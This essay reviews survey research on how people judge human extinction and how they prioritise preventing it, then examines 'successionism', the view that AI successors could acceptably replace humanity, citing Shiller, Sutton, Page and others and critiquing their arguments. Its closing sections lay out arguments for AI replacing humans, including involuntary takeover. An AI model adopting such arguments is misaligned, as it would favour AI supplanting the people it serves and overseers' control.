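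The comparison is also hard to interpret because, if the total is fixed, a longer future must have fewer people at any one time, and people may simply like small populations. Caviola and colleagues found signs of this when they asked Americans to choose between happy civilisations that would last millions of years and differ only in size. On a scale where 7 is a strong preference for the larger civilisation, the average was 5.12 for 10,000 people versus 1,000, and 4.33 for 10 million versus 1 million. For 10 billion versus 1 billion it was 3.71, slightly in favour of the smaller civilisation. The median ideal size was 1.5 million, close to the 1 million in the poster's longer future. Participants had read that there would be no overcrowding and that several Earth-like planets would be available, but some still mentioned overcrowding in their comments.

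The two futures also differ in how many people are alive when they end, with a billion in the shorter one and only a million in the longer one. Anyone who imagines a violent end might choose the longer future because its end would kill 999 million fewer people. The same attention to victims seems to lead people to give less weight to the second difference in the two-stage task.

Asking about smaller populations would solve the first problem. In the study of happy civilisations, people preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000. If they still chose 1,000 people at a time for 3,000 years over 10,000 at a time for 300 years, a preference for small populations could not explain that choice.

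Another result in the same study suggests that people want humanity to continue. Caviola and colleagues asked a second group for the ideal size of a civilisation in which everyone is unhappy. The median answer was 100, although the obvious answer is zero. The researchers could not explain this, but suggested that people may want humanity to go on existing for its own sake.

Coleman and colleagues planned a further study to test whether people find more meaning in their own lives when they know that humanity will continue. If so, part of the harm of extinction would fall on people already alive, provided they live long enough to know about it. They would feel this loss for decades under universal sterilisation, but not in the plain version of the two-stage task, where everyone dies at once. This may be one more reason why the sterilisation version produced a different result in Britain.

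### Large numbers

The case for finding extinction uniquely bad rests on how many people could live in the future, and people respond weakly to large numbers. Caviola and colleagues cite a 1992 survey by Desvousges and colleagues, whose participants would pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. People also tend to respond to proportions. In an experiment by Bartels that Caviola and colleagues describe, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. The two-stage task uses percentages, which makes 80% easy to compare with the remaining 20%, while the plain version gives no figure for the future.

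Caviola and colleagues' own results show how little population size can affect people's judgments. They asked 213 Americans which of two civilisations would be better, one with 1,000 people at a happiness level of +100 or one with many more people at +50. On a scale from 1 for the small civilisation to 7 for the large one, participants told to answer quickly averaged 2.71 when the large one had 100,000 people and 2.91 when it had a billion. Those told to think hard averaged 3.28 and 3.55. Making the large civilisation 10,000 times bigger therefore raised the average by only about a quarter of a point. If L levels off like this, Bostrom's 10^16 future lives will seem little more important than a few billion.

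But people do not always ignore large numbers. When the civilisations were unhappy, the preference for the smaller one grew stronger as the numbers increased. On the same scale as before, where 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, the average fell from 3.04 for thousands to 2.32 for billions. If participants could not grasp a billion, the size of an unhappy population should have stopped mattering too. So some of them may believe that, beyond a certain point, more happy people add little value. If so, they give a long future less weight than Parfit did because they disagree with him, and a better sense of the numbers would not change their minds.

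### Can anyone be wronged by not being born?

Perhaps many people do consider the future but believe that a person who never exists cannot be wronged by it. The philosopher Narveson wrote in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Someone who applies this view strictly will choose the first difference, unless they also care about the loss of knowledge and culture. Reminding them about the future should not change their choice.

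Two studies by Caviola and colleagues tested whether people agree with Narveson. In the first, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives are neither happy nor unhappy, and rated whether adding one more person would make it better or worse. On a scale where 4 means no change and 7 means much better, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. Participants therefore saw the first change as about as good as the second was bad. In the second study, with 369 participants, adding a happy person scored 5.64 in an empty world and 4.74 in a world of 10 billion. Participants could also answer that the question made no sense or that they didn't know, and fewer than 2% did.

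So the average participant is not neutral about making happy people. Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier study by the economist Spears, which asked whether a couple deciding to have another child should consider how the child's life would go. Nearly 75% thought the child's happiness and suffering were both morally relevant. Only 15% thought suffering was relevant but happiness was not.

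These results are tentative. Caviola and colleagues preregistered neither of their two studies, and they recruited online volunteers. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, Reinstein called the work a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what the general public thinks. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated it for The Unjournal, was only weakly confident that people reject neutrality, because he expects their answers to depend on which populations they can choose between. In the first study of extinction, the average answer to a similar question was only slightly above the midpoint.

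People might also think it good for happy people to exist but see no duty to create them. Caviola and colleagues raise this possibility, and report that in preliminary studies people demanded more happiness when pushing a button to create a population than when only judging it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* gives the average requirement for pushing the button as roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. A person who thinks like this could agree that never being born wrongs nobody and still consider a world without people a great loss. The two-stage task is about badness, so such a person could choose the second difference, but some participants may have taken "badness" to mean how badly someone has been treated.

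The rival reading explains little of the variation in people's attitudes. In the first study by Schubert and colleagues, people who thought that a new happy person improves the world were more likely to find extinction bad, but the correlation was only 0.22, which could account for about 5% of the variation (the correlation squared). The correlation for expectations about the future was 0.51, which could account for about 26%.

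The utopian version puts a rough limit on how many people could hold the strict view. Someone who gives unborn people no weight should not care how happy they would be, yet 77% of the British participants who saw the question and 67% of the Americans chose the second difference. That leaves 23% and 33% who might hold the strict view, and some of them may have had other reasons for their answer. The true share could be higher if some people who hold the strict view chose the second difference because of the lost knowledge and culture rather than the lost happy lives. To find out, researchers would have to run the utopian version again without the sentence about knowledge and culture.

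## How much do people want extinction prevented, and who does not mind it?

Most people want governments to do more to prevent human extinction, but they rank it well below healthcare, poverty and education. Most of the direct evidence comes from the article by Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and Goodwin. Between July 2022 and March 2024, they ran three surveys to measure people's beliefs about extinction and two experiments to test whether they could change those beliefs. They recruited four American samples through Prolific and one Chinese sample through Lucid, both online platforms.

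### How likely people think extinction is

When asked for the chance of human extinction as a percentage from 0 to 100, the median American answered 5% in both 2022 and 2024, although warnings about AI had become common in the news between the two surveys. The averages were much higher, at 20% and 15%, because a minority gave very large figures. About three quarters of each sample put the chance at 1% or more. Coleman and colleagues call these estimates remarkably high and compare them with a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk, whose median estimate was 6%.

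Chinese participants gave a median estimate of 15%. The researchers had expected a lower figure than in the United States, because people in collectivist societies may worry less about technology and tend to be more hopeful about the future. The difference between the countries was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but the samples of 185 and 143 people may have been too small to detect a real one. The questions also differed slightly, because Americans estimated the risk over the next 100 years, while Chinese participants estimated it for "this century", which had less than 80 years left.

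Answers vary a lot with the question. In one of the experiments, the question included nuclear war, asteroids, AI and engineered pandemics as examples, and Americans in the control group gave a median estimate of 12%. YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults how long it would take for humans to die out, and only 3% chose less than 100 years. Another 23% thought humans would never die out, and 27% didn't know. These answers are compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction this century, since someone who gives that estimate should still expect humanity to survive the century.

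Other surveys have found much more pessimism. The Independent reported a 2017 Yale poll in which 39% of Americans put the chance that climate change will cause human extinction above 50%. The question set no deadline, which encourages higher estimates. Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction* reports that in Randle and Eckersley's 2015 survey of four Western countries, 54% put the risk of "our way of life ending" within 100 years at 50% or more, though a way of life can end without anyone dying. In the University of Wollongong's *Many fear the worst for humanity*, the researchers interpreted the answers as expressions of general fear and a loss of faith in progress more than as considered estimates of risk.

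The 5% figure shows that the typical American thinks extinction this century is unlikely but possible. It would be a mistake to read much into the difference between 5% and, say, 10%.

### A priority, but not the highest

In the 2022 survey, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Coleman and colleagues also asked them how likely extinction this century would have to be for this to be the highest priority. The median answer was 30%, and 71% gave a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, so by their own figures reducing it should not yet be the highest priority.

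If 63% of participants agreed that preventing extinction should be the very highest priority and 71% gave figures that imply it should not, at least a third must have done both. It is easy to agree with a statement that sounds responsible, so the share who would actually choose to put extinction first is probably lower than 63%. But the contradiction is also a reason to doubt the thresholds, which few participants can have thought about before.

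The Chinese participants gave a median threshold of 40%, and 64% of them set it above their own estimate of the risk. Chance could explain the difference from the American result. In both countries, the typical person thinks extinction is fairly likely compared with other disasters, but wants the risk to be several times higher before preventing it becomes the top priority.

People still want to spend far more on prevention. The median American guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and thought it should spend 11%. Both figures are enormous. Governments spend about 2.5% of the world's income on their armed forces, so 11% would be more than four times the world's military budget. Most participants probably had no clear idea how much money a percentage of global income is, so the difference between their two answers is more informative than either figure.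 The 395 people surveyed in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* also tended to think that the government should give preventing extinction a higher priority.

When 251 Americans in the 2024 survey ranked eight issues by importance, however, extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.32 (1 is the most important). Healthcare (2.63), poverty (2.84), education (3.45), homelessness (4.18) and law and order (5.05) ranked higher, and only transportation (5.86) and car crashes (6.67) ranked lower.

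The average result for extinction, sixth out of eight, hides a division among the participants. Its standard deviation was 2.73, the largest of the eight, whereas answers spread evenly over all eight ranks would have given only 2.29. Many participants must therefore have put extinction at or near the bottom of the list, while a sizeable group put it at or near the top.

Fatalism doesn't explain the low average, since 92% of respondents in the 2022 survey thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. In one of the later experiments, 67% agreed to some extent that society could reduce it meaningfully this century. Participants in the ranking survey thought governments had the most power to reduce the risk (5.78 on a scale from 1 to 7), followed by companies (4.87). They rated ordinary citizens at 3.04.

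People may give these risks a lower priority when the word "extinction" is used. In the British poll, 84% wanted the government to have contingency plans for a pandemic, 81% for climate change and 79% for nuclear war. YouGov pointed out that only 43% had chosen nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction. People have other reasons to fear a nuclear war, and plans for one would reduce the risk of extinction whatever the motive. However, YouGov did not ask what respondents would give up for these plans, so the figures cannot be compared with a ranking.

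Concern about human extinction depends on more than how likely people think it is. In a 2023 American poll by YouGov, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the possible end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. The age groups differed less on how likely they thought it was.

### Does a 30% threshold mean that people underweight extinction?

A threshold of 30% seems far too high for an event that would kill everyone. Coleman and colleagues note that many experts would make preventing extinction the top priority at much lower odds because the stakes are so large. Their benchmark is expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. By this standard, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth 100 lives, so it is better than saving one person for certain.

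For someone who counts only people alive today, a 5% chance of extinction this century amounts to 400 million expected deaths out of 8 billion, or 4 million a year. About 60 million people die every year, about 20 million of them from heart and circulatory disease. Extinction would match the toll from heart and circulatory disease at a probability of about 25%. A person who made extinction the top priority only once it became the world's biggest killer would therefore give a threshold close to the 30% that participants gave. Nothing suggests that participants did this calculation, but it shows that their answer isn't absurd on its face.

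What money can achieve matters more than the size of a problem. Suppose a budget could either remove a share *r* of the extinction risk or save *B* lives by other means. If the chance of extinction is *q* and extinction would cost *N* lives, then prevention saves *rqN* lives in expectation. Prevention is therefore the better choice when *q* is greater than *B/(rN)*. The table shows what *B* must be for this threshold to be 30%.

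| Share of the extinction risk that the money removes | Lives it must save elsewhere, counting only the 8 billion alive now | Lives it must save elsewhere, counting Bostrom's 10^16 future lives |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.4 billion | 3,000 trillion |
| 1% | 24 million | 30 trillion |
| 0.01% | 240,000 | 300 billion |

If the money would remove only 1% of the risk, a person who counts only the living must believe, to defend the 30% figure, that the same budget could save 24 million lives over the century through hospitals and poverty relief. That is easy to believe of a budget large enough to be society's highest priority. Someone who also counts Bostrom's future lives in full cannot defend the figure this way. Even if the money removed only 0.01% of the risk, the same budget would have to save 300 billion people elsewhere, which is more than have ever lived. That number falls to 24 million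 only if they think the budget removes less than one part in 100 million of the risk.

People can therefore have a high threshold because they give future lives little weight, because they doubt the money would achieve much, or both. Nearly everyone in the 2022 survey agreed that humanity could reduce the risk "at least slightly", but that fits almost any value of *r*. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge they did not ask about this in detail. Some participants may think prevention is possible in principle but that nobody knows which measures would work.

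There are also reasons to reject expected value as the standard. Many people believe they owe more to those who are suffering now than to those who might be harmed later. Some philosophers hold that no number of trivial benefits can outweigh saving someone from a serious harm. A policy that cuts the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9% lowers each person's chance of dying by one in a thousand. If that is a trivial benefit, then on this view giving it to 8 billion people does not justify letting others die of curable diseases. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, the philosopher Tomi Francis argues against the most popular ways of applying this view to risk and concludes that preventing a small risk of serious harm to a great many people should sometimes come first.

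Attitudes to risk can raise or lower the threshold. If the chance of extinction this century is 5%, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving the century without any effort to save it, so someone who hates to waste money may want the risk to be higher before paying for prevention. But Coleman and colleagues mention a precautionary principle that gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority over lesser goods, which would call for a threshold much lower than 30%. The expected value of humanity's future may also be undefined, as Hayden Wilkinson points out in *The unexpected value of the future*, if very large gains and losses are not improbable enough for the sum to converge. Expected value alone would then never rank one real choice above another.

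The phrase "very highest priority" probably also raised the threshold. A government can have only one highest priority, and some participants may have imagined something like a war economy, in which schools and hospitals get whatever is left. A person could oppose that and still want a tenth of the world's income to go to preventing extinction. We therefore can't conclude from the 30% figure alone that people underweight extinction. A threshold that stayed high even when people compared extinction with a much smaller disaster would be better evidence, and one of the experiments had participants make that comparison.

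### Trying to change people's priorities

In January 2023, Coleman and colleagues asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans to imagine a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people. Participants said how likely the risk would have to be for reducing it to become society's very highest priority, then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The other half answered only the question about the world. The researchers hoped that starting with the city would help people see how much more is at stake in extinction.

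In March 2023, the researchers surveyed another 568 Americans and gave some of them a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value. These participants learned to estimate the chance of an event and the size of its consequences, then multiply the two. In one example, a volcanic eruption was unlikely but could kill thousands of people, so safety measures were worth their cost. Of those who took the lesson, 85% solved at least two of its three practice problems. The researchers then told them to use this reasoning in the rest of the survey.

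Participants in both experiments weighed reducing extinction risks against current issues such as healthcare, education and homelessness. They answered on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring reducing extinction risks).

| | City study, control | City study, city question first | Lesson study, control | Lesson study, after the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
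| Median threshold | 20% | 9.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Threshold above own estimate | 75% | 63% | 61% | 77% |
| Average priority | +0.54 | +0.64 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The city question halved the median threshold, but 9.5% is still very high for anyone who maximises expected lives. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city, so if both risks are equally easy to reduce, the threshold for extinction should be 8,000 times lower. Even someone who would give the city top priority only if its destruction were certain should set the threshold for extinction at 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. The median was 760 times that. The drop after one extra question suggests that many people had not thought about how the two disasters compare. A participant could still reply that losing a million people should not be society's highest priority even if it were certain, since about that many die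 around the world every week.

The lower threshold did not clearly raise the priority people gave to extinction. Coleman and colleagues take this as some evidence that people do not set their priorities by comparing the likelihood of extinction with a threshold. But the experiment was a weak test, because the share of participants whose threshold exceeded their estimate was only 12 percentage points lower in the group that saw the city question. If those 12 percent had all raised their priority by a full point, the group's average would have been about 0.12 higher. It was 0.10 higher, but with groups of this size the margin of error is about 0.18 either way. The result is therefore consistent with thresholds making a moderate difference or none.

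Unexpectedly, participants who took the lesson gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction this century, compared with 12% in the control group. Practice at estimating probabilities may have made them more careful. Their thresholds hardly changed, so more of them thought extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority. Yet their priorities were the same as the control group's. This is better evidence that priorities don't follow from stated probabilities, because the lesson group's median estimate was less than half the control group's. It isn't conclusive, since the lesson also taught that unlikely disasters can deserve attention, which may have cancelled out the effect of the lower estimates.

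Coleman and colleagues' control groups differed enough to give reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities are "relatively fixed". In January, the control group leaned towards extinction prevention by about half a point. In March, another control group, also Americans on Prolific, leaned the other way by even more. The gap of 1.2 points, which the article does not discuss, is about twelve times the effect of the city question. Unlike the March group, everyone in January had just read a scenario in which the whole world's population dies, which may have made extinction seem more urgent. If so, a vivid description can change people's priorities even when an argument can't.

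### People who call extinction neutral or good

Most participants in these surveys called extinction bad. Across the two American surveys and the Chinese one, however, 144 of 579 people (25%) said that extinction in the next 100 years would be neither good nor bad, and 42 (7%) said it would be good. The share who called it good was similar in all three samples, at 6.5% and 6.8% in the American ones and 9.1% in the Chinese one.

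The answers of those 42 people are nearly all the direct evidence on lay approval of extinction, and some of them may not have meant what they answered. If a tenth of the participants clicked at random among the three answers, about 3% of the sample would have chosen "good" by accident, which is almost half the observed share. Attention checks remove only some careless participants.

The neutral group is just as hard to interpret. The survey had no "don't know" option, so anyone without an opinion would naturally have chosen "neither good nor bad". Others may have thought that losses and benefits balance, or that nothing can be good or bad once nobody is left to experience it. Some neutral answers were probably weakly held, given how many people in the 2024 survey shifted towards "bad" on the rating scale.

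Polls that offer extinction as an alternative to something else can be very misleading. In 2020, UMass Lowell's *New UML presidential poll lets you choose* reported that 64% of 440 likely Democratic primary voters in New Hampshire would prefer a giant meteor "extinguishing all human life" to the re-election of Donald Trump. Four years earlier, UMass Lowell found that nearly a quarter of Americans aged 18 to 35 would choose the meteor over either Trump or Hillary Clinton as president. Almost none of these people can have wanted to die with their families. They used the question to show how much they disliked a candidate. A few of the 42 participants who called extinction good may also have been joking or venting.

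Why some people sincerely approve of extinction is mostly conjecture. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rate possible reasons why extinction might be good or bad. Participants rated the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who die as the strongest reasons against it. They thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad, so suffering is only part of what they object to.

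Philosophers have given two main reasons for welcoming extinction. One is the harm humans do to other living things. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Taylor imagined forests recovering and oceans slowly becoming clean after humans disappear, and wrote that the rest of life on Earth would probably greet our end with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'" The other is human suffering. Coleman and colleagues cite David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) for an ethical view in which extinction is bad only if it causes suffering. If nobody suffers from never being born, a peaceful extinction would spare countless people pain.

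Many lay people accept premises that resemble these. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Contraception and Consumption in the age of extinction* found that 73% of respondents to a 2019 American survey agreed that human population growth is driving other species to extinction. The Center campaigns on this issue, and its question was not about whether humans should die out, so someone who agreed may only want smaller families. On suffering, participants in Caviola and colleagues' work on population ethics thought that a world's existence is good only if clearly more than half of its people are happy. Anyone who thinks the real world falls short of that has a reason to call extinction good, but nobody seems to have tested whether people who approve of extinction think this way.

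Neither is much of a reason to support AI successors. Someone who wants the planet left to wildlife has no reason to want data centres and power stations to replace cities, and those who want suffering to end would object to digital minds that can suffer. So it would be wrong to count the 7% as favouring replacement.

The ORI project may give a better picture. Its proposal starts from the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it, and its interviews could show why. No results seem to have appeared yet.

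### Hope for what comes after the end of the world

Some people look forward to the end of the world without wanting humanity to go extinct. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about beliefs about the end of the world in six pilot studies with 2,079 people. They then gave it to 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

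The questionnaire measures how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think God or another supernatural force will, how much personal control they feel over it, and whether they think it will ultimately be good or bad (which the researchers call emotional valence). A person's answer on one measure doesn't determine their answers on the others, so someone can think the end is distant and still look forward to it.

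Nearly a third of participants in the American study believed that the world would end within their lifetime, while only 9% in the British poll thought an extinction event likely within theirs. The countries differ in religion, and the American researchers sought a religiously varied sample, which may not match the whole population. The questions also differ in meaning, because many believers think the world can end without humanity ceasing to exist.

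*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to view the end of the world more positively because they saw it as a necessary step towards a better state. People with no religion scored very low on this measure, called emotional valence. Believers usually hope that the faithful will live on after the world has ended, so their positive view of the end does not imply that they approve of extinction, which would leave a universe with no human beings in any form.

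Belief in an afterlife may also make disasters easier to contemplate. PsyPost describes two studies in which people with a strong belief in an immortal soul read an article about the end of the world. They agreed with it less if they had first answered questions that brought to mind symbolic immortality, such as being remembered after death. The results suggest that some people accept talk of the world ending because it supports their hope of surviving death, but the studies had only 80 and 144 participants, and agreeing that the world will end is different from being glad about it.

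Each participant in Billet and colleagues' main study read about one type of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI. They then said whether they would support extreme measures against it, including martial law and spending a huge part of the national budget. People who thought the end of the world was near were more likely to support such measures, and those who expected God to bring it about were less likely to. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* quotes Billet's explanation that people may feel less need to act if they believe the end is "in God's hands".

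People with a positive view of the end tolerated more risk but also gave more support to extreme measures, which the researchers found puzzling. Billet told DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. Such people might see fighting a pandemic or preventing a war as part of their role. Alternatively, some participants may tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Either way, it is unsafe to assume that people who hope for the end of the world would let a catastrophe happen.

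## What do successionists claim, and how common is their view among AI researchers?

Several well-known computer scientists and technologists have expressed views close to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for worthy AI successors to replace humanity. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI researchers agree. The figure people repeat, 5 to 10%, appears to come from one man's memory of his conversations.

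### The argument in five steps

Successionists rarely set out their argument in full, but most of what they say fits these steps:

1. AI systems could have moral status, meaning that they could matter morally for their own sake.
2. What matters is how much value there is, whoever bears it. A happy life counts the same in silicon as in flesh.
3. AI successors could realise more value than humans can.
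4. Humanity's own continuation adds nothing that outweighs this gain.
5. So replacement by AI successors could be acceptable or good.

A person can accept the first three steps and conclude only that it would be wonderful to create AI successors who live alongside humans. To justify replacement, a successionist also has to show that humans are an obstacle to those successors, usually by arguing that both populations would need the same land, energy and materials.

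A person can also think that extinction would be *less bad* if valuable AI successors outlived humanity, and still consider it a terrible wrong to the people who died. That isn't successionism, because the person still finds the outcome as a whole unacceptable.

### Shiller's version

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, happiness, friendship and creativity. It also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out the traits that spoil human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy, but a designer could choose differently.

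Shiller then needs a reason to care about who lives in the future. Most people agree that it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain today. But climate policy affects which children are born, so the people who suffer under a bad policy would never have existed under a good one. If their lives are still worth living, the bad policy has not made any of them worse off. Shiller infers that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with much less well-being over one with much more. He concludes that people should improve the future whenever they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will live in it, and he calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.

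Shiller then argues that resources are finite, and that the same land and energy could support artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, so the generous choice is for humanity's children to be artificial. Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, people should arrange for the human race to die out and leave its resources to them.

Shiller adds qualifications that most accounts of successionism leave out. He says that nobody may force extinction on living people and that nobody has to kill themselves. He also allows that people may have a right to have natural children, and that humanity might do nothing wrong by continuing to exist. He claims only that stepping aside would be the "good and decent thing" to do. Humanity could shrink gradually. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and a population of 8 billion would take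 33 generations, or about a thousand years, to disappear.

Much depends on whether living people would really lose little. Shiller says the last humans need not despair, because they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. But someone who cares deeply that human life goes on would still lose that, even if their old age were comfortable. Shiller finds this attachment understandable but compares it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

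Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that people's lives may mean more if human-like lives continue after their deaths, and that artificial offspring could help provide this. If so, the last humans would lose less than they fear. But this is an argument for creating artificial offspring, and people could benefit from them without dying out.

Shiller accepts that some readers will treat his paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He names three candidates: that people can create artificial minds and know that they have done so, that human value is replaceable, and that the living owe much to future generations. He finds doubts about artificial minds very reasonable, especially doubts about whether people could know they had created one.

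### Who holds the view, and on what conditions?

Much of what is publicly known about successionists comes from their critics. One critic, Torres, collected many of their best-known remarks in the Truthdig article *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. Short quotations in a hostile article may omit the speaker's caveats, so it is safer to interpret them narrowly.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the clearest early statement of the successionist view. In a 1989 article, he said he "cheerfully" concluded that humanity had entered its final hundred years and that he was offering advice on how to speed up its end. He called the machines that would take over "the children of our minds". He apparently welcomed them as descendants, so he might not approve of machines that inherit nothing from us.

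Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a method of training AI systems through rewards), as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He sets no conditions in either remark on what the successors must be like. Sutton has also described the change as "beyond good and bad", so it is hard to say that he considers it good.

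Jürgen Schmidhuber, another leading AI researcher, often appears on lists of successionists, but his statement is milder. He said that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" in the long run, and that this is okay because they are part of a grander scheme in which the universe becomes more complex. That is compatible with humans surviving in a lesser position.

The views of Google co-founder Larry Page are known almost entirely from other people's accounts. According to Jacobin, he has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), writes that Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015. Truthdig reports that Page expects an outcome "almost certain to be good" if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. As reported,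 this prediction sets no standard for the successors and leaves open whether any humans would survive.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more explicit about the conditions for replacement. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. He asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that carries it now. He suggested that people should let AI carry the flame if it could do so much further and create kinds of bliss and moral value that humans can't imagine. On this account, an unconscious machine would not be a worthy successor, however intelligent it was.

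The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. He too seems to require that successors be conscious. When asked, he confirmed that the "light of consciousness" e/acc wants to preserve does not have to be human. The movement is divided on replacement. The investor Garry Tan, a supporter, has denied that e/acc means replacing humans with robots, and one issue of its newsletter called human flourishing a core value. Torres suspects that such denials are marketing, but some supporters may simply want faster technology and not want humans to disappear.

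One of the most radical statements in Vox's report came from a researcher at a major AI company, whom Samuel met at drinks after the symposium. He said it would be okay if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. This standard is much easier to meet than Faggella's, since a system trained on every book ever written but conscious of nothing would meet it but would presumably fail Faggella's.

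### If succession is inevitable, is it good?

Many of these people say that AI will replace or surpass humans whatever anyone does. Sutton has called succession inevitable. According to Torres, Page thinks that nobody can or should stop cosmic evolution. Verdon argues that humans are badly adapted to life on other planets, so some other form of life will spread to the stars "one way or another".

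None of this shows that replacement would be good. Everyone's death is inevitable, but that does not make death good or give anyone permission to bring it forward. The five-step argument does not include a claim of inevitability, and someone who accepts the argument could think replacement very unlikely.

If replacement were inevitable, that would show at most that resisting it is pointless, and only if its timing were inevitable too. A delay of 120 years would let practically everyone alive today live out their lives, which is worth a great deal to them even if AI takes over afterwards. Verdon's point about the stars would still hold if humans took ten thousand years to build the machines that go there, so it gives no reason to hurry.

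The claim is also hard to reconcile with what its supporters do. Moravec suggested ways to help the process along, and Verdon wants people to build superintelligent machines as soon as possible. Their efforts make sense only if human choices affect when or how AI takes over. If those choices do matter, people have to decide whether they want it to happen.

### Value to whom?

Samuel objects that nothing is valuable from a cosmic point of view, because value is always value *to* someone. Humans are valuable to humans, so they need not let another species replace them just because an imaginary judge would rate it higher.

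Successionists can accept that value is always value to someone. If AI successors are conscious, their lives will be valuable to them, and successionists can ask why humans should count only what is valuable to humans. Shiller thinks preferring one's own species is the same kind of mistake as preferring one's own race.

However, the comparison with racism works only if there is a victim. Racists mistreat people who already exist, but if humanity decides not to build successors, there is nobody to mistreat. Unless people have a duty to create happy beings, they are free to prefer a human future. Shiller tries to give them a reason to create such beings with his Future Beneficence Principle, but he doesn't claim that they have a duty to do so.

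AI successors could have moral claims once they exist. If they have moral status, it would be wrong to enslave them or switch them off for convenience, and they would be entitled to decent treatment and perhaps a share of the world's resources. But they would not be entitled to the whole world or to humanity's extinction, even if they were more capable than humans.

Samuel's objection therefore works against the idea that humans *must* accept being replaced, but it doesn't show that replacement would be bad if people freely chose it. Samuel also accepts that humans won't look the same in a thousand or a million years, and thinks the older kinds of humanism, which value humans exactly as they are, are an inadequate guide.

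### Would existing people be killed or dispossessed?

Any sudden replacement of humanity would destroy the lives, families and plans of eight billion people. Shiller avoids this objection by ruling out force. But his peaceful version works only if every community on Earth stops having children or, for many generations, has too few to replace itself. Some would certainly refuse, and humanity would survive because nobody would be allowed to force them.

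In reply to the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, Shiller says his proposal would be compatible with keeping "a token number" of people in small communities. But then humanity would not be extinct, and he would be proposing a much smaller human population alongside a large artificial one.

Sutton and Verdon do not rule out force in their public remarks. Truthdig points out that most philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists who favour human extinction insist that it be voluntary, while the accelerationist view is compatible with an involuntary or even violent takeover.

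A successionist who cares only about total well-being could reply that 8 billion deaths are few compared with the trillions of lives to come. But the same reasoning would justify killing any group of people whose homes could go to a larger or happier group. Most people who reject that reasoning in ordinary life will also reject it for AI replacement. They may still accept replacement that happens through free choices over many generations, but that view is much more modest than "we should not resist".

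### Could anyone tell whether the successors were conscious?

If the successors had no experiences, replacement would leave a universe full of activity in which nothing mattered to anyone. Shiller argues that if artificial parts can do everything neurons do, people could combine them into a creature that acts just as we do. People would then be under considerable pressure to think that it also has experiences, much as they attribute experiences to animals that behave and think like us.

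The comparison with animals is weaker for today's AI. Developers train chatbots on human writing, so a chatbot will talk about its feelings whether or not it has any, whereas a dog doesn't learn to whimper from human descriptions of pain. Shiller requires similar behaviour to come from similar mental processes, and nobody can easily check whether it does.

This doubt lowers the expected value of replacing humans with AI. Let *L* be the value of the human future, as before, and *S* the value of a future in which conscious AI successors replace humans. Let *c* be the probability that the successors are conscious, and assume that their future is worth nothing if they are not. Let *H* be the harm replacement would do to people alive today, and *G* any further value in humanity continuing for its own sake. Replacement has a higher expected value than a human future without AI successors only if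 *cS* > *L* + *H* + *G*.

The most favourable case for a successionist is one in which nobody is harmed and humanity's continuation has no value of its own, so *H* and *G* are both zero. Even then, if the successors have a 50% chance of being conscious, their future must be worth more than twice the human one for replacement to be better. If the chance is 10%, it must be worth more than ten times as much.

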